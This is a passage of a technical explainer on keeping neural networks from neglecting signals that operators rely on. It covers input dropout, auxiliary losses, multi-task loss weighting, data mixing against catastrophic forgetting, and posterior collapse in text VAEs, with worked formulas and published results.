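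Shikada and colleagues raise the dropout rate to 0.6 over the first 60,000 of 300,000 training steps and lower it to zero over the last 60,000. Ending without dropout lets the network adjust to its normal operating conditions, but it also restores the original incentive to ignore some inputs. In the two-sensor example, training without dropout would return $w_2$ to zero if it went on long enough, regardless of earlier training. Any later fine-tuning on complete inputs tends to have the same effect. An operator who relies on a signal that dropout preserved should therefore keep some dropout in every later stage of training, or test after each stage that the signal still affects the output.

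### Hiding an input to break a shortcut

Developers of robot policies also apply dropout to an input to make the policy rely on it less. Human demonstrations of a task tend to follow similar paths, so the current position of the robot's arm is often nearly enough to predict the next movement. A policy can then imitate the demonstrations well by continuing the usual path and making little use of the images, but it fails when an object is in a new place.

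Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SLA*, hide the robot's state at random during training to discourage this shortcut, reduce overfitting to the demonstrated paths, and make the policy rely more on camera images. Across eight real-world test conditions, the finished model succeeded 24.0 percentage points more often than $\pi_{0.5}$, the pretrained policy they started from. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of state dropout, because they also trained the model on more robot data and aligned its visual features with those of a 3D perception model.

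The same step can help or hinder oversight, depending on what "state" means and who relies on it. In Shikada and colleagues' robot, the state is the motor currents, and the training is meant to keep the policy using them. An operator might also rely on the state, checking a robot by comparing its movements with its joint readings. State dropout copied from a standard training recipe could weaken the link between those readings and the robot's behaviour, even as its success rate improves.

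## Auxiliary losses that make the network predict a neglected signal

An *auxiliary loss* can make the tank's controller carry the temperature in its hidden state, which input dropout can't do. The engineer attaches a second head that predicts the temperature from the hidden state and adds that head's error to the loss, so predicting the temperature becomes a training goal in its own right.

### The loss and its gradient

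Suppose that shared layers with weights $\theta$ turn the input $x$ into a hidden state $h = f_\theta(x)$. A main head $g_\phi$ produces the system's output, and an auxiliary head $a_\psi$ predicts the neglected signal $t$. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{main}}\big(g_\phi(h),\,y\big) + \lambda\,L_{\text{aux}}\big(a_\psi(h),\,t\big),$$

where $y$ is the main target and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the auxiliary loss. With $J = \partial h/\partial\theta$, the gradient for the shared weights is

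$$\nabla_\theta L = J^\top\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{main}}}{\partial h} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{aux}}}{\partial h}\right).$$

The gradients from the two heads add up at $h$ and flow back together. The auxiliary term contains neither $y$ nor the main head, so it is present even when the main error has fallen to zero or $t$ is unrelated to $y$.

If the auxiliary head is linear, with weights $c$, and its loss is half the squared error, then

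$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{aux}}}{\partial h} = (c^\top h - t)\,c.$$

Each training step pushes the hidden state along $c$, the direction the head reads, in proportion to the head's error. The push disappears once the head predicts $t$ perfectly, no matter how it does so.

The linear networks that Zhang and colleagues analysed give a sense of the speed. A pathway that serves only the auxiliary loss grows at $\lambda$ times the rate of one that serves the main objective. If the temperature has unit variance and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the controller takes about 10 times as long to start carrying the temperature as it took to start using the precise gauge. The float took about 42 times as long. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the temperature would take about 100 times as long, and training might end first. (Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight, weaken this effect.)

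The gradient of the auxiliary loss reaches only the layers between the input and the point where the head attaches. Later layers may still discard the signal, so an operator who wants to read it near the output needs a head there. If the engineer blocks the gradient at $h$, the auxiliary loss no longer changes the shared layers, and the head becomes a probe.

### An input turned into an output

A neglected input can be used as the auxiliary target. Caruana and de Sa (1996), in *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors*, showed that some inputs help a network more as targets than as inputs. They trained small networks to compute a smooth function of A + B from binary codes for A and B, then supplied one extra number, the same function applied to A − B.

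As an extra input, this number made no difference, because A − B is uncorrelated with A + B. The average error was 0.0647 with it and 0.0648 without it. As an extra output, it lowered the error to 0.0631, a small but statistically significant improvement. Both functions require the network to decode A and B, so the extra target gave the hidden layer more training in decoding them.

Caruana and de Sa also supplied A and B directly, with varying amounts of noise. The extra numbers were more useful as inputs when the noise was low and as outputs when it was higher. As inputs, the noisier numbers could make the network worse than if it had never received them, because with only 50 training examples it learned to rely on them and learned less from the clean binary codes. The noisy numbers never did any harm as outputs. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Benefitting from the Variables that Variable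 Selection Discards* (2003), took inputs that an automatic selection procedure had discarded and used them as outputs, which often improved performance on the main task.

This method has a serious limitation for oversight. If the engineer removes the float from the controller's inputs and makes it a target, the network learns to predict the float from the precise gauge. The hidden state then contains the expected float reading rather than the actual one. If the precise gauge sticks, so does the prediction. The operator can still compare the prediction with the actual float and treat a lasting gap as a sign of a fault, but the controller never receives the float's reading.

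The engineer could instead keep the float as both an input and a target. Caruana and de Sa mention promising early results from using features both ways, provided that the network can't copy the input straight to the output. They wanted to improve the main task, and copying would defeat that purpose. For oversight, copying is fine as long as the copy passes through the hidden state that the operator wants to read. If a connection carried the float around the shared layers to the auxiliary head, the network could minimize the auxiliary loss without keeping the float in that hidden state.

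### Predicting rewards and hidden outcomes

Reinforcement learning was an early home for auxiliary losses because rewards are often rare, which leaves an agent with little to learn from. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, built an agent called UNREAL by adding three losses to A3C, a leading method at the time:

$$L = L_{\text{A3C}} + \lambda_{\text{VR}}L_{\text{VR}} + \lambda_{\text{PC}}\sum_c L_Q^{(c)} + \lambda_{\text{RP}}L_{\text{RP}}.$$

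- $L_{\text{VR}}$ (value replay) trains the agent's estimate of future reward again on stored experience.
- $L_Q^{(c)}$ (pixel control) trains a head to estimate how much each action could change the pixels in cell $c$ of a grid laid over the image.
- $L_{\text{RP}}$ (reward prediction) trains a head to predict from three frames whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero.

On 13 levels of a 3D game, UNREAL raised the average score from 54 to 87 per cent of an expert human's. It also matched A3C's best score in about a tenth as many steps, on average. These gains are over a 2016 baseline, so they are a poor guide to what the same losses would add to a current agent.

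The reward-prediction head attaches to the image-processing layers, below the agent's memory layer. It can therefore help the agent recognise images that precede a reward, but its loss doesn't train the memory layer to retain them.

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, predicts quantities that are hidden until the game ends. The players compete to surround territory, and a program that learns by playing itself gets only one result per game, a win or a loss. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, added heads that predict the final score and the eventual owner of each point on the board. On a board of width $b$, the ownership loss is

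$$-\frac{1.5}{b^2}\sum_{l}\sum_{p} o(l,p)\,\log \hat o(l,p),$$

where $o(l,p)$ is 1 if player $p$ ends up owning point $l$, 0 if not, and 0.5 if the players share it, and $\hat o$ is the prediction. A board has $b^2$ points, so the ownership loss has a total weight of 1.5, the same as the loss for predicting the winner.

Wu explains the benefit with the example of a game lost because the network misjudged one region of the board. The result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership errors are concentrated in that region. In ablations, which remove one component at a time, Wu found that the ownership and score targets made learning noticeably more efficient. They still helped at the end of the runs, when the networks played at about the level of human professionals. Adding a head that predicts the opponent's next move gave a modest but clear benefit. Wu also notes that there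 is little theory on when an extra target will help.

People could use the ownership head for oversight, since it maps which stones the network predicts it will lose. But according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo doesn't use the outputs of these heads when it plays. The outputs therefore show what an observer can read from the hidden state, but not whether the choice of move depends on that information.

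An auxiliary target can counteract a shortcut, as state dropout does in robots. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla and colleagues (2019) trained a policy to imitate recorded driving in simulation, with camera images and the car's measured speed as inputs. A stationary car in the recordings usually stays stationary for a while, so the policy tended to stop and not start again. They added a head that predicts the car's speed from the image features, which pushes the visual layers to encode cues about how fast the car should be going.

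### Reconstructing the input

When engineers don't know which signals they will need later, they can train a head to reconstruct the whole input. This requires no labels, but it treats all detail as equally worth keeping. In three maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues found that a reconstruction loss sped up early learning but led to worse final scores than no auxiliary loss. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better than reconstruction, and learning to control the changes worked best.

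They suspect that reconstruction put too much emphasis on irrelevant parts of the image, since objects that give a reward are rarely in view. The agent's network has to compress each frame of 21,168 numbers into a layer of 256 units, so encoding wall textures leaves less room for the objects that matter. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that giving pixel control too large a weight will also bias the features, towards whatever changes the pixels most.

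Reconstruction is also a weak way to protect a small signal. A warning light that covers 20 of a frame's 7,056 pixels makes up about 0.3 per cent of the image, so a network can leave it out of the reconstruction with hardly any effect on the loss. Training the network to predict the light directly is better when an engineer knows that it matters.

Reconstruction can help when the whole input is relevant. In *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained networks to imitate classical algorithms, such as sorting and graph search, one step at a time. Their system, ReNAR, adds a loss for reconstructing the algorithm's current state from the encoder's output, with $\lambda$ set to 0.1. It also replaces the usual linear encoder with a more powerful one. Average accuracy over 30 algorithms rose from 83.6 to 87.1 per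 cent, while training time rose from 0.52 to 0.79 GPU hours.

The reconstruction loss may account for little of that gain. With the old linear encoder, it brought only marginal improvements on some of the tasks. The paper also describes accuracy on graph tasks as stable for every $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.2, where 0 switches the loss off. Graph tasks had one of the largest gains, from 86.7 to 93.8 per cent, so the new encoder probably accounts for much of that increase.

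A variant of ReNAR hides part of the state and reconstructs only that part, so the encoder has to learn how the parts of the state depend on one another. It reached 88.4 per cent, but this figure is inflated because it uses the best of five masking rates for each type of task.

Masking may fail to preserve a particular input, because the network may fill the gap from another input. In *Structured Latent Modeling for Supervised Multimodal Information Decomposition*, Huang, Srivastava and Wang (2026) use a masked loss that reconstructs features only within each input. They add it because their encoders compress the raw inputs, and later layers cannot restore what an encoder has discarded. This kind of loss would suit the float, since the precise gauge alone predicts about half of the float's variance. The operator needs the other half, which reflects the float's departures from the precise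 gauge.

### Predicting one input from another

Training a network to reconstruct one input from another may help it learn to combine them. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto examine this idea after studying how a temporary fault early in training can leave a network unable to use an input properly. They compare this effect to a lazy eye in childhood, which can cause permanent damage if doctors correct it too late.

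The researchers cut small photographs into a left and a right part and fed each to its own pathway of an image classifier. The pathways have separate early layers, and their outputs are added together before entering shared layers. The two parts are equally informative, so any lasting imbalance between the pathways must come from the training. In the *blur deficit*, the right pathway received images at a quarter of the normal resolution for the first phase of training. The researchers then restored the sharp images and trained for another 180 epochs.

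To measure which input a unit depends on, they hold one input fixed, vary the other and record how much the unit's activation changes. For unit $i$ of a representation $f$ with inputs $A$ and $B$, the *source variance* is

$$\mathrm{SV}_i(A,b) = \mathrm{Var}\big(f(A,B)_i \mid B=b\big),$$

and the *relative source variance* is

$$\mathrm{RSV}_i(a,b) = \frac{\mathrm{SV}_i(A,b)-\mathrm{SV}_i(B,a)}{\mathrm{SV}_i(A,b)+\mathrm{SV}_i(B,a)}.$$

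A value of 1 means the unit responds only to $A$, −1 means only to $B$, and 0 means equally to both. For example, if $A$ and $B$ are independent and have equal variance, a unit that computes $3A + B$ has a value of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8.

After normal training, most units responded about equally to both sides. After a long enough blur deficit, they responded only to the side that had been sharp from the start, and 180 epochs of sharp images didn't change that. Accuracy fell much less, because the network could classify most photographs from one side. Deeper networks suffered more lasting damage.

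In the *dissociation deficit*, both sides were sharp but came from different photographs, and the network had to name the subject of one or the other, chosen at random. Almost every unit then came to respond to only the left or only the right, even after long training on matching halves. The network still used both inputs but had lost the ability to combine them within a unit. Ablating one input at a time would probably not reveal this, because removing either side would still change the output.

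Light input dropout didn't prevent the damage caused by blurring. When Kleinman and colleagues hid each side 10 per cent of the time, the units became just as one-sided, and after a long deficit the class could no longer be decoded from the neglected pathway. Dropout changes which weights are best, but a nonlinear network that starts from a bad state may never reach them.

The damage had a larger effect in a video task that required naming an action from two frames of a clip. Either frame alone shows little of the motion, so the network can't compensate by relying on one. Training on mismatched frames for 20 of 120 epochs reduced final accuracy by up to 20 per cent, depending on when those epochs occurred.

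Kleinman and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to reconstruct frames after hiding 75 per cent of the image patches. The visible parts of one frame help fill gaps in the other, so this objective rewards the network for learning how the frames relate. Afterwards, they fine-tuned the network to name actions. A period of mismatched frames now had a much smaller effect on final accuracy, whenever it occurred.

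This is encouraging evidence for cross-input reconstruction, but it doesn't test reconstruction as an auxiliary loss. The robust network trained for 800 epochs on reconstruction alone and then 20 on the labelled task, whereas the fragile one trained only on the labelled task. Their learning rates also differed. During the deficit, the fragile network trained on labels that matched only one of its two frames, while the robust network used no labels and so avoided this mismatch. A better test would train both networks on the labelled task and add the reconstruction loss to only one.

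The robust network's units also remained fairly specialised. Before fine-tuning, their relative source variance fell into two clusters, and fine-tuning made the distribution only slightly more balanced. Robust accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a network's units combine inputs.

### A world model that lost sight of the ball

In a recent case, an auxiliary loss restored a signal that the system clearly needed. A *world model* predicts how a scene will change after each action, so that a planner can test actions before taking them. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) studied LeWorldModel, which encodes each video frame as a short list of numbers called the latent state. Given an action, it predicts the next latent state instead of the next image.

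Latent states are easiest to predict when they are all identical, so LeWorldModel has an extra loss that forces them to spread out. This prevents total collapse but doesn't determine which parts of the scene the latent states describe. Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a planner that has to move a red ball to a target while a white ball bounces around. The encoder tracked the white ball and ignored the red one.

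Zhu and colleagues added a small head that predicts the balls' positions from the latent state, with $\lambda = 0.1$. The target consists of sines and cosines of the coordinates, summed over balls that look alike, so it doesn't depend on an arbitrary numbering of the balls. The same loss also trains the model's predicted latent states, but Zhu and colleagues didn't update the head on those predictions because they feared that doing so would make training unstable.

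| Measure, with one bouncing ball | LeWorldModel | With auxiliary head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning success, 4 steps ahead | 1.1% | 92.4% |
| Planning success, 8 steps ahead | 0.0% | 62.1% |
| Correlation with the red ball's position | −0.010 | 0.431 |
| Correlation with the white ball's position | 0.423 | 0.325 |

The correlations measure how closely the distance between two latent states tracks the distance between the ball's positions in the corresponding frames. The model represents the white ball slightly less well than before, which matters little here. On four standard tasks where LeWorldModel already worked, success rose by 2 to 5 points. With 250 test episodes per task, individual gains of that size are unreliable, though all four tasks improved.

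These results depend on labels from the simulator. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an object detector could supply them for real video, but didn't test that. The larger difficulty for oversight is that someone has to know before training starts which objects matter.

### When the head does the work

The auxiliary loss falls if the shared layers make the signal easier to read or if the head gets better at reading it. Only the first helps the operator. Zhu and colleagues kept their head to two layers because they noticed the original problem returning with slightly deeper heads. They give no figures for this, but it could happen because a strong head can extract the ball's position from a faint trace that the encoder happens to pass on. The head's error then approaches zero, and so does the auxiliary loss's gradient to the encoder.

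The position is still stored in that case, but a simple probe can't read it. It may also take up so little of the latent state that it barely affects the planner, which compares whole latent states. An engineer who wants a linear probe to read a signal should therefore train with a linear head and put any extra capacity in the shared layers. ReNAR's results are consistent with this, since its reconstruction loss helped little until the encoder was powerful enough.

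Targets that are easy to predict cause the same problem even when the head is weak. Suppose an alarm sounds in one frame out of every thousand. A head that always gives the alarm a probability of 0.1 per cent has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.008, so learning to detect the alarm can lower the loss by at most that much. If half of the training examples contain the alarm, the loss from guessing is 0.69, and the gradient towards detecting it is far larger. Jaderberg and colleagues balanced their reward-prediction examples in this way, which was safe because that head's output plays no part in choosing actions.

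### Choosing the weight

Published values of $\lambda$ vary widely.

| System | Auxiliary target | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo | owner of each point | 1.5 in total |
| KataGo | opponent's next move | 0.15 |
| KataGo | final score | 0.02 for each of two losses |
| UNREAL | next reward | 1 |
| UNREAL | pixel control | 0.01 to 0.1 in the 3D game |
| ReNAR | current state | 0.1 |
| ReNAR with masking | hidden part of the state | 1 |
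| LeWorldModel with auxiliary head | object positions | 0.1 |

An engineer can't copy one of these values directly, because the effect of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the loss. Changing a target from metres to centimetres multiplies its squared error by 10,000. Comparing the sizes of the main and auxiliary gradients at the hidden state is more informative. The engineer can then try several weights, measuring both the main score and how well a newly trained probe can recover the signal.

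If the hidden state is too small, no weight preserves everything. Imagine that the main objective requires the controller to track the level and, with a tenth of the importance, the rate of inflow. The auxiliary loss adds the temperature. If the three are independent and have unit variance, a linear network's loss is

$$e_{\text{level}} + 0.1\,e_{\text{inflow}} + \lambda\,e_{\text{temperature}},$$

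where each $e$ is a squared error. With three hidden units, the network can carry all three signals, and any positive $\lambda$ is enough if training lasts long enough. With two, it carries the two signals with the largest weights. Below 0.1, the auxiliary loss achieves nothing. Above 0.1, the network carries the temperature and drops the inflow altogether. Larger networks rarely face such an abrupt choice, but the same competition could explain why reconstruction harmed the maze agents.

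### Stored but never used

An auxiliary loss preserves a signal but doesn't train the main head to use it. With three hidden units, the controller encodes the temperature perfectly, but the main head's best weight for it is still zero. This is enough if the operator only wants to read the temperature.

Training an auxiliary head to predict the float's reading isn't enough, because that head could display the reading accurately while the main head still follows a precise gauge that is stuck. An operator who assumed the controller was acting on the displayed reading would then be wrong.

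Sometimes a system's design ensures that a stored signal is also used. LeWorldModel's planner chooses actions by the distance between the predicted latent state and the goal's latent state, so once the red ball's position contributed substantially to that distance, it affected the plan. The tank controller's design doesn't ensure that the float reading is used, so the engineer would also have to hide or corrupt the precise gauge's reading in some training examples.

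## Training one network on several tasks

An engineer could give the tank controller's network a second task, such as running a heater. The heater task would have its own training data, output and test score, and the network couldn't do it well without using the temperature. If both tasks share the network's early layers, those layers have to carry the temperature as well as the level.

This is *multi-task training*. The engineer minimises a weighted sum of the tasks' losses, as with an auxiliary loss, but people also want the second task, controlling the heater, done and will test it. If the shared layers stop carrying information about the temperature, the heater's test score drops, so the engineer notices. The network also uses the temperature to control the heater, although the part that controls the level can still ignore it.

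Training on a second task preserves only as much of a signal as that task requires. If the second task is just to switch off a heater above 60 degrees, the network could keep track of whether the temperature is above 60 and lose the exact temperature.

### Help and interference

In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) trained small networks to steer along simulated roads, using a strip of 32 pixels as input. Networks that learned only to steer often ignored lane markings, which take up little of the image, are sometimes missing and vary in appearance. Caruana added eight tasks, such as locating the centreline and the edges of the road. With these tasks, the steering error was 16 per cent lower than for the best single-task network and 28 per cent lower than the average for single-task networks. It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the lane markings, since five of the eight tasks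 concerned other features of the road.

The gain depended on what the extra labels contained. When Caruana shuffled them among the training examples, the networks did about as well as networks trained on a single task. Related tasks can help because they provide several noisy labels for the same feature, and the network can average out the noise. They can also help because a feature that is hard to learn from one task may be easy to learn from another.

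Extra tasks can also interfere with one another. Caruana trained one network to predict what a robot would sense 1, 2, 4 and 8 metres ahead, and compared it with a separate network for each distance. Joint training reduced the error by about 10 per cent at 4 and 8 metres, but increased it by 2.7 per cent at 1 metre. That increase is not statistically significant, but Caruana suspects that joint training often helps hard tasks at the expense of easy ones. If so, extra tasks would do little to improve a main task that the network already does well.

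Tasks in the same network may also make little use of each other's features. Caruana trained one network on 120 related functions and found that the more two functions had in common, the more they relied on the same hidden units. Functions with no variables in common tended to use different units. The network could therefore represent the temperature for the heater task in hidden units that have almost no influence on the level control. The best results usually required more hidden units as the number of tasks grew.

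In one experiment with language models, the benefit of extra training data depended on the task it covered. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to find the best move in a chess position. With 100,000 training positions, the largest model found it 20.6 per cent of the time. Adding 200,000 examples of the same task raised this to 22.2 per cent, while adding 200,000 examples covering legal moves and the position after a given move raised it to 22.6 per cent. Extra tasks that involved counting pieces or rearranging the text of the board helped less, and less consistently.

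The extra task that most improves performance on the main one may be meaningless to people. In *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning*, Goldfeder, So and Lipson (2025) trained a network to sort photographs into 20 broad categories. Accuracy rose from 71.9 to 75.5 per cent when the network also had to learn finer categories defined by people, and to 76.2 per cent when it instead learned finer categories that a reinforcement learning system generated to improve the main score. The difference between the two kinds of categories is small, but an engineer who chooses extra tasks only for their effect on the main score could preserve nothing that an operator can interpret.

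### A formula for the benefit

*An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella, 2026) works out how much a second task helps in a simple case. In its *teacher-student* setup, a fixed network (the teacher) generates the correct answers, and a second network (the student) learns from noisy copies of them. Each network has a hidden layer shared by its two outputs, one for the main task and one for the auxiliary task.

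The main loss has a weight of 1 and the auxiliary loss a weight of $\beta$. The correlation between the weights that the two outputs place on the hidden units is $\rho$. If $\epsilon_0$ is the student's final error when it trains on the main task alone, its error with both tasks is

$$\frac{\epsilon_{\text{main}}}{\epsilon_0} = 1-\rho^2\,\frac{\beta(1-\beta)}{1+\beta}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\beta^2+2\beta-1=0$, so the best weight is $\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.41, for any $\rho$ above zero. The table shows the change in the main error.

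| Auxiliary weight $\beta$ | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.41 | 0 | −4% | −17% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | +17% | +67% |

The case $\rho=1$ shows where these numbers come from. The two tasks are then identical, so the student gets two noisy labels for each example. Averaging the labels reduces the noise, but adding the second loss also makes each training step larger, which lets more noise into the weights. At $\beta=1$, the noise variance halves and the effective learning rate doubles, so the two effects cancel.

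The final error is proportional to the learning rate, so an engineer could get the same 17 per cent reduction without a second task by lowering the learning rate by 17 per cent, though training would be slower. This can make comparisons misleading. If the engineer gives the main loss a weight of $1-\beta$ instead of 1, setting $\beta=0.5$ halves the main task's learning rate and therefore its final error, so even an entirely unrelated second task appears to help.

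The best weight $\beta$ depends on how noisy the extra labels are. If their noise has twice the standard deviation of the main labels' noise, the best $\beta$ falls to 0.12 and the largest possible gain to 6 per cent. If it has half the standard deviation, the best $\beta$ is 1.24 and the largest possible gain is 38 per cent.

The formula assumes a linear network, fixed and correct output weights of equal overall size, equal noise in the two sets of labels, a small constant learning rate and an endless supply of new examples. The student is as large as the teacher, so one set of weights can solve both tasks perfectly and the tasks don't compete for capacity. The 67 per cent increase in the table therefore comes entirely from noise, and competition for capacity could add to it.

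Milanesio and colleagues found similar curves in nonlinear networks, where the auxiliary task also had a larger benefit that the formula doesn't cover. They solved the training equations for 900 combinations of teacher and starting weights, and the student reached the correct solution in 51 per cent of them without the auxiliary task and 92 per cent with it. They drew the two outputs' weights independently, so $\rho$ was zero on average. Both tasks still depended on the same hidden features, which probably explains why one could help with the other.

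The extra output in Caruana and de Sa's experiment helped for the same reason, even though it was uncorrelated with the main output. A task counts as unrelated here only if it shares no useful features with the main task.

An unrelated task probably won't improve main-task performance, though the theory doesn't prove this. The formula gives no gain at best, and a real network has to split limited capacity and training time between the tasks. An engineer who adds the heater task to preserve the temperature signal should expect slightly worse level control and decide whether keeping the signal justifies that loss.

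### When gradients conflict

Two tasks interfere during training when a step that reduces one loss increases the other. Suppose the main loss has gradient (1, 1) with respect to two shared weights, and the extra task's loss has gradient (−3, 1). The tasks conflict because the inner product of these gradients is negative (−2). For a small step, each loss falls by the learning rate times the inner product of its own gradient and the combined gradient.

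| Method | Combined gradient | Fall in main loss | Fall in extra loss | Equivalent weight on extra task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main task only | (1, 1) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Equal weights | (−2, 2) | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Fixed weight of 0.5 | (−0.5, 1.5) | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Gradient projection | (−1.6, 3.2) | 1.6 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Multi-objective step | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

With equal weights, the extra task's larger gradient cancels out any progress on the main task. *Loss weighting* corrects this by scaling down the extra task's loss. In this example, any weight between 0.2 and 1 on that loss reduces both losses.

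*Gradient projection*, used in PCGrad, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. The main gradient becomes (0.4, 1.2), the extra one becomes (−2, 2), and PCGrad adds them. *Multi-objective optimisation* looks for a Pareto-optimal solution, where no loss can fall without another rising. MGDA, the version in the table, averages the gradients using the weights that give the shortest average. In this example, this reduces both losses equally.

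Both methods produce a weighted sum of the original gradients, so at any single step suitable fixed weights would move the network in the same direction. The methods may have an advantage over fixed weights because they can change the weights during training.

Fernando, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization*, apply this approach to neglected sensors. They give each sensor $k$ its own head, which predicts the main target from that sensor alone with loss $f_k$. If $f_k^*$ is the lowest loss that sensor could reach, the training objective is

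$$f_{\text{main}}+\lambda\max_k\,(f_k-f_k^*).$$

The extra term trains whichever sensor is furthest from its own best performance. In the tank, this gap starts at 0.99 for the precise gauge and 0.5 for the float, so the precise gauge gets the extra training first. The float starts to get it once the precise gauge's gap has fallen to 0.5. The float's training no longer depends on the small error that the precise gauge leaves behind.

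This method doesn't help with the thermometer, because temperature alone can't predict the level and the thermometer's gap is zero from the start. As with any auxiliary loss, the main head may still make little use of the float.

### Fixed weights and adaptive methods

Researchers disagree about whether adaptive methods are worth the extra effort. In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, Gama and Grassi (2025) compared equal weights with various adaptive methods, then tested fixed weights on three problems. The table gives the average change in performance relative to training a separate network for each task.

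| Problem | Tasks | Equal weights | Tuned fixed weights | Best adaptive method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlapping digits | 2 | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes | 3 | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| Properties of molecules | 11 | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Tuned fixed weights came close to the best adaptive method on all three problems. Gama and Grassi found that the adaptive methods' weights settled during training, which helps explain why fixed ones can work. But they took the fixed weights from a completed run of an adaptive method, so tuning required an extra training run. On the molecules, one set of weights obtained this way gave results ranging from about −50 to −95 per cent. *AutoScale* (2025) also identifies finding good weights as the main difficulty, since the usual search requires several training runs, and proposes a way to find them in one.

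Adaptive methods also have weaknesses. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (2025) warns that fixed weights can leave some tasks poorly trained, but reports that existing adaptive methods can do much worse after rescaling a loss nonlinearly, such as by taking its logarithm.

The averages also treat every task as equally important, which is rarely true when one task is there to support oversight. In the digits problem, the network had to classify one digit and reconstruct another. Equal weights reduced classification performance by 1.0 per cent and reconstruction by 16.9 per cent. The best adaptive method reduced them by 1.7 and 2.6 per cent. An operator who cares mainly about classification would slightly prefer equal weights, but one who relies on the reconstruction would much prefer the adaptive method. Gama and Grassi note that they didn't study auxiliary tasks, where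 the priorities are unequal by design. With only one main task and one oversight task, an engineer can try several fixed weights and compare both scores directly.

Gama and Grassi argue that conflicting gradients explain when adaptive methods help. They measured the cosine similarity between each task's gradient and the average gradient. It was about 0.7 in several two-task problems where equal weights did well, about 0.45 with three street-scene tasks, and about 0.3 with the 11 molecular properties. But part of this decline follows from the number of tasks. If the gradients were the same length and at right angles to each other, they wouldn't conflict, yet the similarity would still fall from 0.71 for two tasks to 0.30 for 11. Inner products between pairs of gradients would measure conflict better.

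Better weighting doesn't always remove interference between tasks. When the network had to reconstruct both overlapping digits, every weighting method performed about 20 per cent worse than separate networks, and most assigned the tasks nearly equal weights.

### Keeping old abilities during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on new data can damage a network's existing abilities, because the new loss does nothing to maintain them. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*. The usual remedy is to mix some of the old training data into the new, which amounts to multi-task training with the old ability as the extra task. If a fraction $p$ of the examples is old, the old task has weight $p/(1-p)$ relative to the new one, or about 0.05 when 5 per cent of the data is old.

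If the old data is no longer available, Caruana suggests using the old network to label the new inputs. The engineer then trains the new network to reproduce these labels while it learns the new task. The new network also learns the old one's mistakes, and the method works poorly if the new inputs don't cover the situations that matter. For example, fine-tuning a controller on data from a cool tank would not train it to recognise dangerous heat.

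The amount of old data needed depends on whether one set of weights can solve both tasks. Suppose a network has two weights, both starting at zero. The old task's error is $w_1^2$ and the new task's is $(w_1+w_2-1)^2$. Fine-tuning on the new task alone changes the two weights equally and stops at 0.5 each. This raises the old error from 0 to 0.25, even though $w_1=0$ and $w_2=1$ would solve both tasks.

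Mixing in any amount of old data eventually corrects the error on the old task, but a small amount works slowly. With 5 per cent old data, that error climbs to 0.22 before falling, and reducing it to 0.0025 takes about 70 times as long as reducing the new task's error to 0.01. With 50 per cent old data, the error on the old task peaks at only 0.08. An engineer who stops training as soon as the network learns the new task could therefore conclude that mixing doesn't work, when the fraction of old data was just too small for the length of training.

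If the tasks need incompatible weights, longer training doesn't help. Suppose one weight has to be 0 for the old task and 1 for the new one. With 5 per cent old data, the weight settles at 0.95, which leaves the old task with a squared error of 0.90. The engineer has to use much more old data or a larger network.

The training mixture also has to include the input format people will use. Kim and colleagues trained their chess models on positions written either in a compact one-line notation or as a text diagram of the board. Adding the related chess tasks in the one-line notation raised one model's accuracy in that notation from 17.2 to 18.5 per cent, but its accuracy on diagrams, which were absent from the training data, fell from 15.2 to 7.7 per cent. The other two models had no such loss, so this isn't a general rule. Testing only in the notation used for training would have missed the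 drop. In a separate experiment on predicting the next position, training on both notations gave better results in each than training on that notation alone.

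## Latent codes that a strong decoder ignores

A network can also ignore an internal signal, such as a code that one part produces for another part to use. Researchers have tried both a form of input dropout and an auxiliary loss on the same ignored code in a *variational autoencoder* (VAE) for text.

A text VAE encodes a sentence as a latent code, a short list of numbers. Its decoder then reconstructs the sentence one word at a time, using the code and the preceding words. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) wanted the code to hold properties of the whole sentence, such as its topic and style. An operator could then read the code as a summary of what the system was about to write. Without special measures, nearly all their training runs produced a code that held no information about the sentence and a decoder that used only the preceding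 words. Researchers call this *posterior collapse*, and *λ-VAE* (2026) reports that it still happens to some degree in most practical training runs.

### Why the code ends up empty

For a sentence $x$, the encoder outputs a distribution $q(z|x)$ over possible codes, and the decoder receives a random sample $z$ from it. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the sentence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\Big[\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \;\le\; \log p(x).$$

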